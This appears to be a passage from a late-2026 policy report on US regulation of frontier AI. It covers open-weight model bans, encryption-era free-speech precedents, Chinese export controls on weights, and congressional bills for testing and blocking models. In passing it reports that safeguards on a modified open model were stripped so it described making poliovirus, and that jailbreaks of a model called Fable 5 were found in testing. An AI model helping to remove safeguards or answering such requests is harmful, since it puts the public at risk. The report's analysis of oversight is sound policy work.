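President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told Commerce to study open-weight models. NTIA received 332 comments and reported in July 2024 that there was not enough evidence to determine whether restrictions were justified or to rule them out in the future. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time".

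NTIA based its analysis on marginal risk, meaning the danger an open-weight model adds beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. It asked the government to track how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, and to prepare thresholds for action. It also saw a weakness in waiting for evidence, because proof that a model is dangerous might come only after its release.

The risk has grown since then. In UK AISI's tests, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026 matched the hacking ability of an American closed model from four months earlier, and NTIA had no comparable result to consider.

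But an American ban would also achieve less than it would have in 2024, when Meta was a leading publisher of weights. By mid-2026, Chinese laboratories supplied nearly all up-to-date open models, according to *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*.

CAISI now does much of the monitoring that NTIA recommended, including measurements of the lag. The government has still not published a threshold at which it would act.

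### Would a ban on publishing work?

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the government should include open-weight models in its testing program and ban any that fail. He says users can sometimes remove a model's safeguards within minutes. In his example, a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. The example doesn't show that the instructions would have worked.

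MacCarthy answers the objection that nobody can enforce such a ban by arguing that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban can reach all of these companies. The memory calculation above supports him for the largest models, because a criminal group without 13 H100s has to rent them.

However, NTIA notes that the French company Mistral released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator that could be ordered to remove it. MacCarthy compares his ban with gun control, but each gun has to be made in a factory, while copying a file costs almost nothing. A Chinese military laboratory has its own chips and does not need Hugging Face. The ban would stop ordinary companies most reliably, hinder criminals somewhat, and barely affect foreign governments. MacCarthy recognizes the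 problem of offshore users and proposes cooperating with China to address it.

A ban on open weights that covered only American developers would have removed Amazon's Ergo and left a stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, online. Amazon released Ergo's weights on December 1, 2026, as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

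A restriction would achieve more if an American developer planned to publish a model clearly more dangerous than any already available to download. The government could test such a model before release, when a restriction could still keep the weights private, but the current voluntary framework seems to exclude open-weight models. MacCarthy is therefore more persuasive about testing than about banning.

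Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that removing material on cyberattacks lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot then published the weights on November 4.

Filtering is harder to undo than a trained refusal because the model never learned the missing material. But the filtered model did far better than its predecessor, which scored 33%. Filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement, probably because a model that is good at ordinary programming can work out much of what was filtered out. Someone with the weights could also train the model on the missing material. Filtering may work better in biology, where a model is less likely to work out a dangerous laboratory method from general knowledge.

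Any ban on open-weight models would take useful tools away from defenders. A security team can run such a model on its own machines, without showing its code to an outside company, and can fine-tune it for its own systems. Academic researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally. A ban would hurt these users more than most attackers, because these users would obey it.

### How the encryption controls of the 1990s worked

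The United States has tried to stop people from publishing software before. In the early 1990s, the State Department treated encryption programs as munitions. After President Clinton transferred nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department in late 1996, exporting it generally required a license for every country except Canada. Posting a program online counted as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from getting it. The government didn't restrict printed code, so a professor could mail a book of source code abroad but needed a license to send the same text on a floppy disk.

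Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle that was less than four printed pages long. He sued when the State Department told him he needed a license to publish it. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges ruled for him. They held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The license requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get government permission before they speak. They found it unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the president, and applicants couldn't appeal a refusal to a court.

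The ruling has no legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion less than five months after it came out, when the full court decided to rehear the case (Ninth Circuit, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein challenged the new rules too and lost in 2003, because the judge found he had no standing to sue (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*).

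The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) still stands, but it decided less. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his course website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that national security can outweigh that protection. It sent the case back to a lower court to consider the relaxed rules. Neither case produced a final judgment that the controls were unconstitutional, and the government largely gave them up before the courts could decide.

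### Are weights speech?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented Bernstein, argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the encryption controls. It considers export controls especially open to abuse when the government imposes them without clear standards.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, disagrees. He argues that a programmer can read source code and understand its ideas, but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. He compares weights with object code, on which the Bernstein panel expressly gave no opinion. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also argue that weights should not get First Amendment protection.

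Rozenshtein seems right about the main difference. Snuffle fit on four pages, whereas a trillion weights printed at 500 to a page would fill two billion. Researchers do study weights to learn how models work, but they use computers to do it, and they can publish their findings without publishing the weights. The paper that describes a model and the source code that trains it have a much better claim to protection, so a rule on weights should not cover them.

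Rozenshtein acknowledges limits to his argument. A ban on weights could violate users' rights if it stopped people from using a model at all, just as the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. He thinks this seldom matters because most people use models over the internet. It would matter more if the government also restricted that access, as Commerce did in June.

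If a court treated weights as speech, the outcome would depend largely on the type of rule. The Bernstein panel's objections would apply strongly to an unpublished letter with no criteria, and less to a published threshold with deadlines and a right of appeal. Under Junger, the government would have to show that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way". The government would have trouble showing this for a ban on an American model weaker than one already available from China.

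### How allies reacted

The June order restricted access to two models, not the publication of weights, but it gave foreign customers a reason to want their own weights. At the G7 summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron spoke at a lunch attended by President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to National Law Review, he warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would damage both the economies that rely on American AI and the American companies themselves. The R Street Institute likewise saw the order as encouraging other countries to build their own systems.

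A country that holds a model's weights doesn't have to worry about a supplier cutting off its access, but few countries can train a leading model. National Law Review notes that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Many "sovereign" models are therefore built on weights from another developer. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its national model to a Qwen base.

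By mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers with many different models. This figure is weak evidence of a reaction to the June order, because OpenRouter serves only part of the market, Chinese models are cheap, and their share had been growing before June. The figure does show that customers who distrust American suppliers have alternatives. Just Security concludes that export controls can still delay a rival but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

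### Which other governments control weights?

The EU and British export control lists do not appear to include AI model weights as such, and neither does the Wassenaar Arrangement's list of dual-use items, which 42 countries agree on. Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so a new entry would be hard to adopt. The Wassenaar list's general notes also exempt software and technology in the public domain, much as the American exclusion does.

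China objected in January 2025 when the United States added model weights to its export control list. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025) quoted the commerce ministry as calling the rule a misuse of export controls. On October 16, 2026, the same ministry proposed its own control on weights, using the U.S. threshold of 10^26 operations. The United States removed weights from its list a month later.

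The table compares the two, based on Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) for the Chinese terms.

| | US entry 4E091 (never enforced) | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Weights covered | Closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations | Models with at least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-10 ranking in certain abilities |
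| Weights already public | Not covered | Not covered |
| API access | Not covered | Not covered |
| Running the model on servers abroad | License or exception needed | License needed |

China would also prohibit exports of models trained on what it classifies as "core data". The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds that a Chinese company running a model on its own servers abroad could qualify for an automatic license.

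ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations, but four had more than 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. So the parameter limit is the one that currently matters, though developers could design models to stay just below it. The top-10 test is vague because the draft names no ranking body and accepts many kinds of ranking, including rankings by usage.

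China's draft treats publication less generously than American law, under which publishing the weights is enough to take them outside the rules. The Chinese exemption covers only technology that is already public, which a new model isn't until its developer posts it. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry promises automatic licenses for open-source releases, which would let exports go ahead once the company registers. Beijing would probably learn of a release before it happened, and it could later stop making the licenses automatic.

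The catalog was still a draft in mid-November, but a temporary duty to register exports has applied since October 16. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal says this duty already covers a Chinese company that licenses its weights to a foreign customer. The registration form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. ChinaTalk expected companies to rush to release large models before the rule became final. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the announcement, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

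Opponents of US limits on publishing model weights base much of their argument on the availability of Chinese open-weight models, but Beijing may soon have the power to reduce that supply. If it did, copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro would stay in circulation, but the weights of its successors might not be published. American developers such as Amazon would then supply a larger share of the world's best open-weight models, and a US rule on publishing weights would have a much larger effect.

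## What would the bills in Congress change?

Most of the bills would give the federal government a new power to stop an American company from releasing a model to anyone, including Americans. Depending on a bill's wording, that could cover both publishing a model's weights and running a chatbot. None had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, will expire.

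*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three leading proposals. All three would set up a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would go furthest, with government evaluators working inside AI companies.

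Three other proposals would divide the work in different ways. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June, and the FRONTIER Act developed from it. The American AI Security Act would have the NSA review models. Anthropic circulated its own bill privately until Politico published it in October.

### Who would test, who could block, and who would hear an appeal

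| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model | On what showing | How a developer can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present law, as Commerce used it in June | CAISI and other agencies, by agreement | Commerce, for foreign users only | No published standard | Within Commerce, with narrow court review |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Private verifiers | A court, if a state or federal attorney general asks | A verifier finds the product too dangerous to release | Contest the request in court |
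| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Licensed private verifiers | The secretary of commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | A hearing at Commerce, then federal court in Washington |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | The new Commerce regulator | None, since release needs approval | Usual court review |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The secretary of commerce | Unacceptable danger under government standards | The sponsors promise due process |
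| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The government, under Commerce rules | The developer has not carried out NSA recommendations | Usual court review |
| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluators who need no license | A court, if the government asks | An imminent catastrophic risk | Contest the request in court |

"Usual court review" is the default for federal agencies, though Congress can change that in a bill's final text. Under this review, a company can generally ask a judge to overturn an agency's final decision as arbitrary. ECRA exempts BIS from this review, so a company that challenges an export order has to argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Almost any of these bills would therefore give developers better protection in court than they had in June.

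The proposals also differ in what happens if the government doesn't act. The MONITOR Act would keep a model off the market until an official approves it, while Anthropic's draft would let it stay on the market until the government persuades a judge otherwise. The American AI Security Act falls between the two. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and that the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

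The MONITOR Act's approval requirement is a smaller change than it sounds. The Center for American Progress argues that officials were already approving releases in July, when the administration gave OpenAI permission to launch GPT-5.6 widely. A license would at least make someone responsible for the decision.

### A legal footing for CAISI

CAISI exists by decision of a commerce secretary, and a later secretary could abolish it. The Great American AI Act draft would establish it by law. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Section 102 would also move CAISI out of NIST and give it $100 million a year and a role close to a regulator's. That annual amount is seven to ten times what CAISI gets now, depending on how one counts its loan. Vedomosti reports that the funding would run from 2027 to 2029.

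The draft would give CAISI authority over private testers, called independent verification organizations. These organizations would monitor the most powerful models and report to CAISI at least twice a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article supporting the bill. The draft also includes a voluntary federal testing program, described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

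If CAISI left NIST, it could have its own budget and a head who reports to the secretary. But developers trust NIST partly because it doesn't regulate anyone, and CAISI would lose that advantage by licensing their verifiers. The Cato Institute points out that the sections establishing CAISI have an expiry date, so the change might not be permanent.

The FRONTIER Act took a different approach in July. It would have a new under secretary of commerce for AI security write the rules and license the verifiers. Critics fairly objected that *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, as one post was titled. The bill defines the under secretary in a single sentence, as someone the secretary appoints, and none of its nine sections covers the office's staff or budget. Yet the office would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations.

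The SAFE AI Act would turn CAISI, which has depended on developers' goodwill, into a regulator. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

### What would happen to BIS?

Congress has previously considered giving BIS explicit authority over AI models. The ENFORCE Act, a bipartisan House bill of 2024, would have amended ECRA to let Commerce control exports of AI systems that threaten national security and stop Americans from working with foreigners to develop such systems. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, but it expired in January 2025 without becoming law.

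If the bill had passed, Lutnick would not have needed to stretch the power over emerging technology to cover Fable 5. It would have settled who had the authority but not improved how officials used it. BIS could still have acted by private letter, and ECRA's limits on court review would still have applied. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, has the same weakness.

The 2026 bills would mostly create a separate system alongside export law. A new regulator wouldn't by itself reduce BIS's power, so one Commerce office could approve a developer's release while another sent the developer an is-informed letter. Congress would have to rule this out expressly.

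The July FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders "the exclusive means by which any federal actor may restrict a frontier model" on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The clause covers the president too. It doesn't mention BIS or export law, but under it no other law would authorize such a restriction unless that law refers to this section of the Act. A developer could sue to stop a restriction imposed without following the procedure.

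The clause applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason. BIS could therefore write its next letter about espionage or diversion to foreign armies, and argue that it was not claiming an imminent catastrophe. Lutnick's June letter warned about foreign military intelligence, but David Sacks had spoken of a "cyber weapon", and Anthropic could have cited that remark as evidence of the real reason.

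### June 2026 under the FRONTIER Act

The July text, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The secretary can restrict a model quickly by issuing a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment that such a risk is present or impending. A final order requires a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding.

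Suppose the act had been in force in June, and Anthropic had applied on Monday, June 15, both for a hearing and for Commerce to lift the order.

| Date | What happened | What the July bill would have required |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Lutnick sent a letter that gave no evidence. | An order stating the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them |
| June 15 | Commerce had not explained the order to Congress. | A copy of the order and its preliminary basis to four congressional committees by this date |
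| June 23 | Legion LegalTech sued. | No court review of a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds |
| June 29 | Fable 5 was still offline. | A decision on the request to lift the order |
| June 30 | Lutnick withdrew the requirement. | No further step |
| July 15 | Fable 5 had been back for two weeks. | A decision after the hearing |
| July 27 | | Expiry of the provisional order, if it was still in force |

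The act would probably not have ended the restrictions much sooner. Anthropic would mainly have gained more information. Commerce would have had to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order, unless the danger was too imminent, which Commerce would have had to explain in writing. At the hearing, Commerce would have had to justify the order, and Anthropic would have seen everything Commerce relied on, including Amazon's report if that was the basis.

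Commerce would have found a final order hard to justify. Amazon's examples were minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and the act excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form. But Anthropic's best argument, that Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, would not have been enough, because the exclusion requires a source "other than a foundation model". Commerce might have had a stronger case with the British jailbreak, but it would still have needed to connect a few malicious steps to a billion-dollar incident.

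The act would also have given the Commerce Department more power. The June letter applied only to foreigners, but under the act the secretary could have suspended Fable 5 for everyone, or for chosen groups or uses, and could have stopped Anthropic's own staff from using it. Because the act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party in interstate or foreign commerce, no one would have had to decide whether a chat with a user in Paris is an export.

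These provisions would apply only to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, but he did not say whether Fable 5 was one of them, so the act might not have covered it. The under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, though lowering it would make more sense if developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computation.

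### The same facts in front of a judge

Anthropic's October draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported that month. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so Commerce could have sought one on Friday night. But Fable 5 would probably have stayed online, because Commerce would have needed more evidence than a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, and Anthropic could have called the CAISI researchers to testify. By Anthropic's account, they had found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

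That is a good result if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic said. But if officials had known of a real danger and couldn't yet prove it, the model would have remained available while they collected evidence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already in Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. Unless the draft also limited export law, Commerce could have sent the same letter without going to a judge.

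Anthropic has since moved closer to its critics' position. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline of a different law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the outline includes independent testing, government power to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor.

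A review before release would not necessarily have prevented the June dispute. A person close to Anthropic said the US government had tested and approved Fable 5, and the weakness that alarmed officials became known afterwards. Any approval system therefore also needs an emergency power, with rules for using it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security such a power, might not have helped either. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers incidents outside red-teaming and other structured tests, and Amazon's researchers seem to have found their jailbreak by testing.

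### Private verifiers or government testers?

Supporters of private verifiers expect competition to make the verifiers do good work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* argues that no developer wants a verifier known to be slow or incompetent, and that Commerce could revoke the license of one that did biased or shoddy work. The article in the Washington Examiner adds that paying CAISI to run the tests would not be enough, because the necessary tests don't exist yet.

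A developer that chooses its own verifier may also want a lenient one. Suppose five licensed verifiers would fail a certain model with probabilities of 30%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 5%. If the verifier is assigned at random, the model has a 17% chance of failing. A developer that knows how strict each verifier is can choose the last one and cut that chance to 5%.

The July FRONTIER Act has some protection against this. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the industry, and the under secretary could order a second assessment to check the first. The Government Accountability Office would report on the market every year. But the act also shields licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Verifiers may not take the job without this shield, but it removes one of the usual penalties for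 careless work.

The case for government testers is stronger when there are few companies to test. Commenting on a developer's blueprint for regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier laboratories at about five and argues that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from nothing. It warns that a requirement for government testing is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. Representative Josh Gottheimer, the sponsor of the American AI Security Act, says outside testers also lack the security clearances to replace the government.

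Third Way's *Check Before Launch* favors mandatory vetting by either CAISI or private verifiers, and says both options depend on proper funding for CAISI. CAISI would need to grow in either case, because someone in government has to understand the tests well enough to notice a bad one.

### How long would it take?

Under the SAFE AI Act, the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the act became law. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the act's biggest problem. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, the evaluators might not arrive until the end of 2028.

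A 60-day NSA review would itself use up half of a four-month lead over open-weight models, the low end of UK AISI's estimated range. Companies would lose sales, and defenders would wait longer for a tool that could help them find weaknesses. A fixed deadline limits the delay, but if a model can be released when the NSA is late, companies have a reason to submit several models at once, and an understaffed agency has a reason to recommend changes it hasn't thought through.

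### Should the Commerce Department have this job?

The leading bills would all put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main business is helping American companies sell things. A commerce secretary who blocks a popular model would hurt an export industry. The secretary may also be able to count an approved model as a success abroad even if it is dangerous. In 1974, Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

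Commerce is still a practical choice because it already has CAISI's testers, BIS's investigators and a relationship with the developers, and a new agency would take years to build. The NSA would have less reason than Commerce to protect sales, but it might prefer to keep a model's hacking abilities for itself.

The bills would strengthen due process more than political independence. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to consult the under secretary before making a finding but could ignore the advice. A technical assessment would be mandatory only if Commerce had already published methods for one, so a secretary could avoid the requirement by not publishing any. Provisional orders wouldn't need an assessment, and an official appointed by the secretary could run the hearing. A secretary acting on instructions from the White House could still take a model offline for up to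 45 days without the testers' support, although Congress would soon know.

A licensing system carries a greater political risk than emergency orders, because officials have to give reasons for an order but can punish a company by not acting on its application. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would be much safer with a firm deadline and a right to sue when an official misses it.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

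The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has been in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stronger laws, which the July text would have barred. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that she had not yet released the revised text. Obernolte, her original partner, has not formally joined the revision.

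The Great American AI Act was divided into separate bills rather than becoming a single one. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. None had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to recombine the pieces for a vote in December, and in late November he still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress began.

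The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft. Its sponsors released an outline on November 19 and the text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. It has one Republican backer, Maloy, and is the only one of the three leading proposals with support from both parties. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act at about the same time. The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, is before two House committees. Anthropic's October bill had no public sponsor.

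Bills still pending on January 3 expire, along with any committee approval. Their sponsors can introduce them again under new bill numbers, but the committees have to start over. A discussion draft doesn't expire, because nobody has introduced it.

The next Congress will probably be friendlier to the stronger bills. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed a bill and everyone voted, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

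According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry and prefers a voluntary accord he signed in September with the heads of the largest AI companies. Some private auditing may begin before any of these bills passes, because the administration's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.
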